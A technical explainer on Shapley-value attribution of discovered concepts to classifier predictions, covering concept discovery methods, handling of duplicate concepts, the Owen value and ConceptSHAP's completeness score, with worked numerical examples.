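# Shapley-value attribution of discovered concepts to class predictions in image and text classifiers

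## Background: classifiers, concepts and the Shapley value

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Shapley-value attribution explains such a model in terms of concepts, which are patterns the model may use, such as stripes, grass or harsh criticism. An analyst finds these concepts, measures how well the model does with each combination of them, and gives each concept a share of the result for a class. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule for computing the shares in 1953, as part of cooperative game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the rule in a method called SHAP, which assigns each input feature an importance value for one prediction. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) applies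 the rule to concepts under the name ConceptSHAP.

Finding concepts and scoring their importance are separate steps. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) found both steps in every concept-based method they reviewed, and showed that an analyst can change one without changing the other. The Shapley value is used in the second step, to score whatever concepts the first step produced.

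### A classifier in two parts

A neural network computes its output layer by layer, and an analyst can split it in two at any layer. The first part, $\Phi$, turns an input $x$ into activations, the numbers that the layer outputs. The second part, $h$, turns those activations into a probability for each class, so the whole classifier is $f(x) = h(\Phi(x))$. This notation follows Yeh and colleagues, whereas Fel and colleagues use $h$ for the first part and $g$ for the second.

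In many networks, activations correspond to positions in the input. The image network VGG-16, for example, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and its fifth convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Each position corresponds to a square of 164 by 164 pixels in the picture, and the squares overlap. Yeh and colleagues treat each square as a part of the input with its own activation vector. In their experiment on film reviews, a part is ten consecutive words. If a network has no such structure, the whole input counts as a single part.

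The layer at which the network is cut affects which concepts can be found. Layers nearer the output cover larger regions and encode more abstract patterns than earlier layers do. Yeh and colleagues start at the layer closest to the prediction and move back until the user is satisfied, so much of the choice depends on the user's judgment.

The 512 numbers for one part are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a concept is represented as a direction in that space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave the standard method for finding such a direction. For "striped", they collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, run both through the first part of the network, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's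 boundary and points to the striped side. Sometimes 30 pictures were enough. The method returns a vector even for a meaningless set of images, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent. Discovery methods look for directions in the activations themselves, without labelled photographs.

A concept score measures how strongly a part of the input matches a concept vector. Yeh and colleagues scale the part's activation vector and the concept vector to length one and take their inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 0.8 means a close match. Low scores indicate little more than the absence of a match, so the method sets every score below a chosen threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.3, a patch that scores 0.8 for stripes and 0.2 for grass keeps its stripes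 score, and its grass score becomes zero. The method then rescales each part's remaining scores to a vector of length one, and the scores of all the parts together describe the input in terms of concepts.

### Why concepts, and why a list of them is not enough

The older way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, a heatmap of how much each pixel matters to the prediction for one picture. Fel and colleagues observe that such maps show where the important region is but not what in that region matters. If a zebra's flank lights up, the classifier could be responding to the stripes, the black-and-white contrast or the outline of the body. The maps also don't show how much a feature matters to a class as a whole. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures whose maps differ in how brightly the ears light up. A person would have to inspect many such maps to judge how much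 ears matter for "cat". Weights on single words have the same limits in text, since a classifier may react to harsh criticism in hundreds of wordings.

Kim and colleagues tested how much people learn from heatmaps. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then indicated roughly whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people recruited online saw saliency maps from two methods and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The concept-based scores did agree with the estimates from the accuracy test. But the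 participants never rated those scores, so the experiment is evidence against these heatmaps and doesn't show how well people read concept explanations.

Those scores come from Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). For a class and a concept, TCAV gives the fraction of the class's inputs for which a tiny step along the concept vector raises the class's output. This relevance score ignores the size of the change, so a concept that slightly raises the zebra output in every zebra photograph scores 1, the same as one that raises it a great deal.

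Yeh and colleagues add that ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still be far from sufficient to explain the predictions. Some concepts may overlap, so that one adds nothing to another, and others may matter only in combination. They give the example of a model whose output is the exclusive-or of several yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of these concepts can predict the output no better than by guessing, and a score based on small steps may miss them. To measure each concept's contribution, an analyst has to choose a quantity for the whole set and then divide it among the concepts.

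### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory supplies the division. The players are whatever receives a share, here the concepts. A coalition is a set of players treated as present while the rest are treated as absent. The payoff, written $v(S)$, is the number assigned to coalition $S$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the terms with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the group's profit with that employee minus its profit without, and it varies from group to group. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these differences over all the groups the employee could join:

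$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, $S$ runs over every coalition without player $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. In *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, Hart explains the fraction by having players enter a room one at a time in random order, each receiving what their arrival adds to the payoff of those already inside. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are in the room when player $i$ enters, which happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders.

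Suppose a classifier recognises the class "zebra" using three concepts: stripes (A), grass (B) and a horse-like body (C). The payoff measures how well the classifier recognises zebras when it can use only a given subset of these concepts.

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With three players, a player's marginal contribution has weight 2/6 when the player joins the empty coalition, 1/6 for either coalition of one, and 2/6 for the coalition of the other two.

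| Concept | Joins | Marginal contribution | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (A) | none | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 2/6 | 1.0/6 |
| | B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 1/6 | 0.4/6 |
| | C | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.6/6 |
| | BC | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 2/6 | 1.0/6 |
| Grass (B) | none | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 | 2/6 | 0.2/6 |
| | A | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| | C | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.1/6 |
| | AC | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 2/6 | 0 |
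| Horse-like body (C) | none | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | 2/6 | 0.6/6 |
| | A | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1/6 | 0.4/6 |
| | B | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 1/6 | 0.3/6 |
| | AB | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 2/6 | 0.8/6 |

Adding the products gives shares of 3.0/6 = 0.50 for stripes, 0.3/6 = 0.05 for grass and 2.1/6 = 0.35 for the body.

Grass alone contributes 0.1, because some zebras stand on grass and the classifier has no better evidence. Once stripes are present, grass adds nothing. Scoring each concept alone would therefore give grass 0.1, while removing each concept from the full set would give it 0. The Shapley value averages over these situations and gives grass 0.05.

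Scoring concepts alone and scoring them by removal both total 0.9 in this game, but only by coincidence. If three concepts yield a payoff of 1 together and 0 in every smaller coalition, as in the exclusive-or example, scoring them alone gives each 0, while scoring by removal gives each the full 1, for a total of 3. The Shapley value gives each concept a third of the payoff.

### The four axioms

Shapley arrived at the formula by listing properties that a division should have, and proved that only one rule has them all.

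Efficiency concerns the total. The shares of all the players sum to the payoff of the full set minus the payoff of the empty set:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

Many texts drop the last term, the empty set's payoff. Hart defines it as zero, and Yeh and colleagues write that the shares sum to the full set's payoff, which is right only when the empty set's payoff is zero. But a classifier still gives "zebra" some probability when every concept is absent. If that probability were 0.02 and every other payoff in the table also rose by 0.02, no marginal contribution would change. The shares would still sum to 0.90, while the full set's payoff would be 0.92. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) treats the empty set's payoff as an intercept, a starting amount that belongs to no player, and adds it to the shares to recover the prediction. The identity is guaranteed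 only for the full set. For example, the shares of stripes and grass total 0.55, but their payoff as a pair is 0.5.

Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal shares. A dummy, a player who adds nothing to any coalition, receives zero. Grass is not quite a dummy, because it adds 0.1 to the empty coalition and to the body alone.

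Additivity concerns games with the same players. If one payoff is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two. The same holds for averages, so if the payoff for "zebra" is the average of payoffs computed on each of a hundred photographs, a concept's share for the class is the average of its hundred shares. Additivity is the property with the least obvious appeal as a matter of fairness, and Hart notes that theorists regard it as a strong assumption.

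The zebra example illustrates the short proof that only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms. A unanimity game has value 1 when every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group are dummies and get nothing. Members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among them. Every game in which the empty coalition has value 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so by additivity a player's share is the sum of its shares in those weighted games. The zebra game is the sum of 0.5 for stripes, 0.1 for grass, 0.3 for the body, −0.1 for stripes and grass together (they overlap) and 0.1 for stripes and body together (they reinforce each other). Splitting the two joint amounts equally gives stripes 0.5 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.5, grass 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 and the body 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35, the same shares as before.

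Other rules give up at least one of the Shapley value's properties. The raw Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, and its shares do not always sum to the required total. It agrees with the Shapley value on the zebra game. In the game where three concepts are worth 1 together and 0 otherwise, it gives each concept 1/4, leaving 1/4 of the payoff unassigned.

### What the practitioner has to decide

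The axioms determine how to divide a payoff once a game is defined. Chen and colleagues stress that a classifier is not a game, so researchers must define a game from it before they can apply the axioms.

The choice of players comes first, because a pattern missing from the list can receive no share, and listing a pattern twice changes the shares of the others. Suppose a discovery method returns two identical vectors for stripes, either of which alone has the same effect as the original. Each then receives 0.25, which seems reasonable, but the share of grass falls from 0.05 to about 0.03 and that of the body rises from 0.35 to about 0.37, although the classifier has not changed.

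Defining the payoff requires choosing what to measure and what "absent" means. An analyst can measure accuracy on a whole class or the probability for a single photograph. ConceptSHAP uses the completeness score, based on how much of the classifier's accuracy the concept scores can recover. Absence is difficult to define. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender among its inputs, in which an absent feature takes the value zero. For the same man and an equivalent model, the share of gender is 0 if male is coded as 0, and −10 if male is coded as 1.

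Calculating exact shares requires the payoff of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added concept, from 8 for three concepts to 1,024 for ten. Yeh and colleagues ended up with 53 concepts for a classifier of 50 animal species, which makes about nine quadrillion coalitions. With more than a modest number of concepts, practitioners have to estimate the shares and accept some error.

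Checking the attributions is the last step, and it is easy to skip because the output looks orderly whatever went into it. Exact Shapley values sum to the right total for any payoff, even one that has little to do with the classifier, so a correct sum only confirms the arithmetic. To find out whether the classifier relies on a concept such as stripes, the analyst has to test the classifier itself, for instance by altering the stripes and seeing whether the prediction changes.

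## Choosing which concepts enter the game

When analysts write down the concepts to test, as TCAV requires, they tend to list what they would look for themselves. For the class "basketball", most would name the ball. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) searched the activations of Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The most important concept they found for that class was the team jersey, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected. Shapley shares can expose a shortcut like this only if the jersey is one of the concepts in the game, which is the main reason to use a discovery method.

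### Clustering and factorising activations

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, works on one class at a time. It takes 50 photographs of the class and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, object parts and whole objects, which gives 7,250 segments in total. ACE enlarges each segment towards the size of a full picture, fills any empty area with grey and runs the result through the first part of the classifier. It then sorts the segments into 25 clusters by k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a preset number of centres. It keeps the 40 segments nearest each centre and drops clusters that are very small or come from only a few photographs.

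Each remaining cluster is a concept, and Fel and colleagues give the cluster's centre as its concept vector. ACE ranks the concepts by TCAV score, but Ghorbani and colleagues note that any other importance score could replace TCAV. An analyst can therefore use the clusters as players in a Shapley game.

When thirty people were asked to pick the odd one out of six images, they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with human-labelled concepts. The segments in a cluster therefore look alike to people, but it is less clear that the classifier uses the same units. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, object that the segmentation algorithm takes no account of the classifier, and that enlarging a segment can distort its proportions and discards its scale. For example, a car wheel that fills the whole picture is unlike most of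 the network's training images.

Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) works on whole images. It collects the activation vectors from every position in a class's images as the rows of a matrix $A$, then approximates $A$ as the product of two smaller matrices, $U$ and $W$, with no negative entries. The rows of $W$ are the concept vectors, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one position contains. Because the method can only add concepts, not subtract them, it tends to find concepts that resemble parts of objects.

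CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization for Explainability) applies the same factorisation to square patches of the images. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues explain in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that square patches still need enlarging but leave no area to fill with grey. CRAFT can repeat the factorisation elsewhere in the network to split a concept into sub-concepts. A player in either method is a single direction. Both methods need non-negative activations, so Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, could not run them on a vision transformer, a type of image network whose activations can be negative.

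### Learning the concepts together

ACE, ICE and CRAFT look for patterns that recur in the activations, and nothing in the search ensures that these patterns are enough to predict the class. Yeh and colleagues build that requirement into the search. They start with $m$ concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and adjust them all at once, together with a small network $g$, to maximise

$$\log h_y\bigl(g(s_c(x))\bigr) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{mK}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{a \in T_k} a \cdot c_k \;-\; \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k$$

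averaged over the training inputs. Here $s_c(x)$ stands for the concept scores of input $x$, and $T_k$ for the activation vectors of the $K$ patches nearest to concept $k$.

The likelihood term, which comes first, is the logarithm of the probability computed for the correct class $y$ from the concept scores. The network $g$, which has 500 hidden units, turns the scores back into activations, and the classifier's own second part, $h$, computes class probabilities from them. The term is high when the scores retain the information the classifier needs. The classifier stays fixed, so this training is much faster than training a classifier from scratch. But a high likelihood doesn't guarantee that each vector stands for one pattern. If one vector mixes stripes with grass and another mixes them in different proportions, $g$ may be able to separate the stripes from the grass.

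The middle term, the average similarity between each concept vector and its $K$ nearest patches, makes the concepts easier to recognise by drawing the vectors towards patterns that occur in real inputs. Yeh and colleagues set $K$ to half the average number of examples in a class. A concept that occurs in far fewer patches than that will have unrelated patches among its nearest ones, which puts rare concepts at a disadvantage.

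The last term penalises similar vectors by subtracting the average inner product over all pairs. Because it is an average, a few duplicates add little to the penalty. With 70 vectors, there are 4,830 ordered pairs, so one pair of identical vectors raises the average by only about 0.0004. Yeh and colleagues started with 70 vectors for their classifier of animal species and afterwards removed 17 that were close to others.

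The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much legibility matters relative to prediction. Yeh and colleagues used 0.1 for both on simple images and film reviews, and 10 on animal photographs, where the network was deeper and the optimisation harder. They advise choosing large weights that still leave a high completeness score, usually above 0.95. On the animal photographs, the score stayed above 0.9 for weights from 2 to 20.

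One test of whether the search finds the right concepts used a classifier whose concepts were known in advance. The images contained up to 15 different shapes, each present half the time, in random colours and places. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels, all of which depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was whether the third shape was present, and another was whether exactly one of the second and third was present. Each discovery method then searched for five concepts in a network trained on these labels.

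Twenty graduate students who knew some machine learning looked at the ten image patches nearest to each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so eight students judged each method. The methods included principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and two versions of ACE. The alignment score, which needs no human judges, measures how accurately the best-matching vectors distinguish images with a relevant shape from images without it.

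| Method | Correct concepts (of 5) | Answers matching the majority (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means on patches | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE on patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE on segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not reported |

The students agreed with one another almost as often about the weaker methods' concepts as about the best method's, so most of the concepts were easy to recognize, but many were the wrong ones. ACE returned the same shape more than once, k-means returned a shape that had no effect on the labels, and one PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten patches.

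The test favoured the method because the analysts asked for exactly as many concepts as there were relevant shapes, a number nobody knows for a real classifier. Cleanly drawn, independent shapes are also easier to separate than grass and rabbits, which appear together in photographs. Grobrügge and colleagues add that Yeh and colleagues never ran a rigorous comparison with people on real pictures.

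### Subspaces and sparse autoencoders

A concept may need more than one direction. Zebra stripes vary in width and angle, so their activations may spread over a plane rather than a line. Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, therefore defines each player as a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of several vectors. MCD expresses each activation vector as a combination of as few others as possible and clusters vectors that appear in one another's combinations. PCA within each cluster then finds the main directions, which span the concept's subspace.

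MCD also groups all directions perpendicular to every concept into one extra subspace, the orthogonal complement, which contains what the concepts miss. For a photograph of a police van, the discovered concepts looked like windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tyres, while the complement covered mainly the background.

Shares are easy to calculate if the analyst cuts the network at its last hidden layer, where only linear operations follow. The raw score for a class, called its logit, is then a sum with one term per concept, one for the complement and a constant. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that each term is the concept's Shapley value in a game where a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' terms. Because concepts in that game never overlap or reinforce one another, the analyst can calculate their shares without going through the coalitions, but this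 shortcut doesn't work at earlier layers.

Grobrügge and colleagues found that people struggled with MCD's concepts, and developed a variant called HU-MCD. It uses the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts, to divide 400 photographs per class into segments. HU-MCD passes a mask through the classifier's layers along with the picture, so the activations depend almost entirely on the segment, whereas ACE fills the area around a segment with grey. HU-MCD then forms subspaces as MCD does.

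In a comparison of HU-MCD, ACE and MCD, 41 people tried to match a highlighted region of a picture to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, where guessing would give 20%. These figures are probably a little high because they leave out participants who scored below 20%. ACE did far worse here than in the 99% result of Ghorbani and colleagues, but this task was harder because participants had to tell apart several concepts of a single class. People who can't tell which of two concepts a region belongs to will learn little from seeing that one has a share of 0.3 and the other 0.1.

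Sparse autoencoders offer many more candidate concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a possible player, and its weight serves as the concept score. Kumar and Ahuja describe the approach as promising and scalable for large language models, and mention recent attempts to apply it to image networks. There are too many directions for Shapley attribution, so an analyst would have to select or group them before computing shares.

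### Shared and class-specific players

| Method | A player is | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | a cluster of image segments | one class |
| ICE, CRAFT | a direction from a matrix factorisation | one class |
| Yeh and colleagues | a direction trained for completeness and coherence | all classes |
| MCD, HU-MCD | a subspace | one class, or all if the user prefers |
| Sparse autoencoder | a direction from a learned set | all classes |

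Shared concepts allow comparisons between classes. In the animal experiment of Yeh and colleagues, one concept represented grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Because the players are the same for all three classes, an analyst can compare how much grass matters for rabbits and for bobcats. If a separate run for each class had produced its own grass concept, the shares would come from games with different players, and a difference between the shares could be due to the players as easily as to the classifier.

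Class-specific discovery focuses on details that matter for one class and might be too rare to surface in a search across all classes. But Kumar and Ahuja argue that concepts found only on images of one class reconstruct the activations of other images with large errors. Those errors would distort a payoff that also measures how well the classifier rejects images of other classes, so class-specific concepts are better suited to questions about that class alone.

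### How the list changes the shares

Adding a second, identical vector for stripes to the zebra game changes the shares of grass and the body, although the classifier and the full payoff of 0.9 stay the same. The shares change because players enter the room in random order.

Grass adds 0.1 if it joins before stripes and nothing otherwise. With one stripes player, grass joins first in half the orders, so its share is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. With two copies of stripes, grass has to join before both, which happens in a third of the orders, so its share falls to 0.033. The body adds 0.3 without stripes and 0.4 once stripes are present. At least one copy joins before the body in two thirds of the orders, so the body's share rises to 0.3 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.367. The two copies divide the remaining 0.50.

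| Copies of stripes | Each copy | Horse-like body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.367 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.380 | 0.020 |

With two copies, the body ranks first. A reader of the chart would conclude that the classifier recognises zebras mainly by their build, when the only change was that the search happened to return a duplicate.

Summing the copies' values gives 0.50 in this game, but the method isn't reliable in general. Stripes overlap with grass and reinforce the body by the same amount, so the effects of duplication on the total cancel out. If stripes overlapped with grass but did not reinforce the body, a single stripes player would get 0.45, while two copies would get a total of 0.467.

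Real discovery methods produce near-duplicates of this kind. ACE, for example, returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three differently or whether they belong together as "ocean". TCAV scores each concept separately, so the repetition did not lower their ranking. Shapley values would split the credit among the three, and each could then rank below a concept that the search happened to find only once.

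### Merging duplicates and grouping players

The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates before computing any shares. Yeh and colleagues drop one of two vectors whenever their inner product exceeds 0.95, so the angle between them is less than about 18 degrees. This step, which they call ad hoc, also reduces the computation needed, since removing 17 of the 70 animal concepts divides the number of coalitions by about 131,000.

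The threshold can merge concepts that differ and miss concepts that are redundant. Two similar vectors might represent zebra stripes and tiger stripes, and removing one would erase the distinction. An analyst should therefore recompute the completeness score after merging and restore the vector if the score drops. Concepts can also be redundant when their vectors point in quite different directions. If manes and hooves always appear together in the data, either concept may give the classifier as much information as both. Two concepts are interchangeable if adding either one to a coalition that already contains the other does not raise the payoff, which the analyst can check on a sample of coalitions.

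Grouping keeps every concept and changes the division. The Owen value, another rule from cooperative game theory, first treats each group as a single player and divides the payoff among the groups. It then divides each group's amount among the members. In terms of the room, players enter in random order but members of a group always enter one after another. For player $i$ in group $G$, with $M$ groups in the set $\mathcal{G}$, the formula is

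$$\phi_i^{\text{Owen}} = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G}\setminus\{G\}} \frac{1}{M\binom{M-1}{|T|}} \sum_{S \subseteq G\setminus\{i\}} \frac{1}{|G|\binom{|G|-1}{|S|}} \bigl[v(T \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup S)\bigr]$$

where $T$ runs over sets of other groups, each present as a whole, and $S$ over sets of fellow members. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, print the binomial coefficients as multipliers, but they belong in the denominators, since the weights would otherwise not add up to one.

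If the two stripes vectors form one group, and the body and grass are groups of one, the stripes group receives 0.50, the body 0.35 and the grass 0.05, as in the original game. Each stripes copy still gets 0.25, and adding more copies would not change the shares of the body and grass. The symmetry axiom now holds only between members of the same group and between whole groups, so a single stripes vector and a concept outside the group may add the same amount to every coalition and still get different shares.

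Grouping concepts also reduces the number of payoffs to compute. Fifty concepts have about 1.13 quadrillion coalitions, but if they form ten groups of five, computing their Owen values takes fewer than 164,000 payoffs, because when a concept is evaluated, every group other than its own is either wholly present or wholly absent.

But the analyst has to justify the groups, because a careless grouping can distort the attributions more than the duplicates did. If one copy of stripes were grouped with grass and the other stood alone, the identical copies would get 0.242 and 0.267, and grass would fall to 0.025, half its original share.

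O-Shap applies the Owen value to the pixels of a single image. It finds small regions by edge detection and merges neighbours when the classifier gives them similar scores. In a test on 50 ImageNet classes, its heatmaps matched object outlines better than those of ordinary SHAP, with an average overlap of 0.34 against 0.28. SHAP was better at matching the boxes around objects, scoring 0.61 against 0.47. Both measures compare the heatmap with the object's location, so heatmaps for a classifier that relies on the background should score poorly.

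Neither result provides much evidence about discovered concepts, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. Their merging rule doesn't carry over to concepts, because grass and a mane might each be worth 0.1 alone without duplicating each other. It is better to group concepts when the angle between their vectors is small, their payoffs show redundancy, or they clearly share a meaning such as "ocean surface". The analyst should fix the groups before seeing any shares.

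### The layer, the number and the nameless

Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 before choosing one near the end. Earlier layers were better at grouping similar textures and colours, and later ones at grouping similar objects. An analyst who suspects that a classifier relies on fur texture should therefore examine earlier layers as well as the last. MCD and HU-MCD restrict the choice of layer because their shares are exact only when all later operations are linear. The approach of Yeh and colleagues works at any layer but requires training $g$. When two neighbouring layers both seem reasonable, running the attribution on each shows how much the ranking depends on the choice.

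Researchers often choose the number of concepts by habit. Kumar and Ahuja cite 10 in ICE and 25 in ACE and CRAFT as arbitrary settings. HU-MCD uses the average number of segments per image. MCD adds concepts until they cover a chosen fraction of the squared length of the class's weight vector, which maps the last activations to the logit. Vielhaben and colleagues chose 0.5, which leaves the other half to the complement.

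More concepts don't always give a better description. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts for seven methods and tried to rebuild the classifier's output from the explanations, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. Sparse autoencoders improved and then fluctuated, while the others, including the method of Yeh and colleagues, gained little or got worse. The test allows only a weighted sum of concept scores at the final layer, which puts the concepts of Yeh and colleagues at a disadvantage because they were trained to work through $g$. With any method, it is sensible to add concepts until the completeness score stops rising, then merge duplicates before computing shares.

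Some of the remaining concepts will have no obvious name. Ghorbani and colleagues found a few incoherent concepts, though never among the five most important for any of their 100 classes. They suggest that the method may have failed, or that some things look similar to the network but not to people. If the second explanation is right, the concept is a real part of how the classifier works. Yeh and colleagues likewise say that when concepts have a high completeness score but make no sense to people, the network may be relying on patterns that are hard to explain.

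Deleting a concept because nobody can name it distorts the attributions to the others. Suppose nobody could name the horse-like body, and the analyst removed it from the zebra game. The full payoff would drop from 0.9 to 0.5, with 0.45 going to stripes and 0.05 to grass. Stripes' share would rise from 56% to 90%, and the explanation would make the classifier look simpler than it is. Vielhaben and colleagues similarly worry that discovery methods that favor legible concepts may make a model appear more interpretable than it is.

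Keeping a concept in the game under a neutral label, such as "concept 12", and showing the patches that match it best is safer than removing it. Leaving concepts out of the figures only is less harmful, but the analyst should print their combined share next to the figure. For example, Yeh and colleagues' figures for the animal classes show only concepts whose nearest patches are similar enough to the concept vector, so the concept with the largest share may be missing.

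## Measuring what a set of concepts contributes to a class

After choosing the players, the analyst needs to score every coalition by how well the classifier would do if it could use only those concepts. The analyst can't directly turn off concepts in the classifier, so ConceptSHAP uses a surrogate model that turns concept scores into predictions, and compares its accuracy with the original classifier's.

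### From concept scores to the completeness score

The calculation starts with the concept scores. Write $a_t$ for the activation vector of part $t$ of the input, scaled to length one, and $c_1, \dots, c_m$ for the concept vectors. With a threshold $\beta$, the scores are

$$u_t = \bigl(\mathrm{TH}_\beta(a_t \cdot c_1), \dots, \mathrm{TH}_\beta(a_t \cdot c_m)\bigr), \qquad s_c(x) = \left(\frac{u_1}{\lVert u_1\rVert}, \dots, \frac{u_T}{\lVert u_T\rVert}\right)$$

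where $\mathrm{TH}_\beta$ sets any value below $\beta$ to zero. For the VGG-16 layer with 49 positions, ten concepts give 490 scores in place of 25,088 activations.

As in the discovery step, a map $g$ turns the scores back into activations, and the unchanged $h$ computes class probabilities from them. Because Yeh and colleagues keep $h$ instead of training a new classifier directly on the scores, the measure stays tied to the architecture and parameters of the model under study.

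The completeness score compares the surrogate's accuracy with the classifier's, after subtracting from both the accuracy of random guessing, $a_r$:

$$\eta(c_1,\dots,c_m) = \frac{\sup_g \,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim V}\bigl[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(s_c(x)))\bigr] - a_r}{\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim V}\bigl[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\bigr] - a_r}$$

Here $V$ is a set of validation examples with their true labels $y$, and $\sup_g$ means the best accuracy that any map $g$ can reach. If a 50-class classifier is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 2% of the time, and the surrogate is right 85% of the time, the completeness score is (0.85 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.94. A score of 0 means the surrogate does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it matches the classifier's accuracy. Scores can fall outside this range, since a surrogate can do worse than guessing or, occasionally, better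 than the classifier.

ConceptSHAP uses the completeness score $\eta(S)$ as the value $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula, so a concept's global share is its weighted average contribution to completeness. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) also recommends the score to people who label concepts by hand, who can add more concepts before computing shares if the score is too low.

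The formula counts matches with the true label, although Yeh and colleagues describe the score as measuring how well the concepts recover the model's prediction. The two measures can differ considerably. A classifier that is right on 90% of images and a surrogate that is right on 88% can disagree on as many as 22%, if they never err on the same image. Kumar and Ahuja rebuilt this surrogate for their own comparison and trained it on the classifier's class probabilities, so it also learned to copy the classifier's mistakes. That is the better choice when the aim is to explain the classifier, and the completeness score should be reported with the rate of agreement between the two models.

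### A payoff for each class

To get shares for a single class $j$, Yeh and colleagues restrict the first accuracy in the formula to $V_j$, the validation examples whose true label is $j$:

$$\eta_j(S) = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim V_j}\bigl[j = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(\hat g(s_S(x)))\bigr] - a_{r,j}}{\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim V}\bigl[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\bigr] - a_r}$$

The probability in the numerator is the surrogate's recall for the class, the fraction of the class's examples that it labels correctly. The constant $a_{r,j}$ is the recall of random guessing, and $\hat g$ is the map optimised for all classes together. The denominator is still computed over the whole data set.

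Keeping that denominator makes the class shares add up. Let $w_j = |V_j|/|V|$ be the fraction of examples in class $j$. Weighting each class's recall by $w_j$ and adding gives the overall accuracy, and the same weighting turns the $a_{r,j}$ into $a_r$. Since every class has the same denominator,

$$\sum_j w_j\,\eta_j(S) = \eta(S)$$

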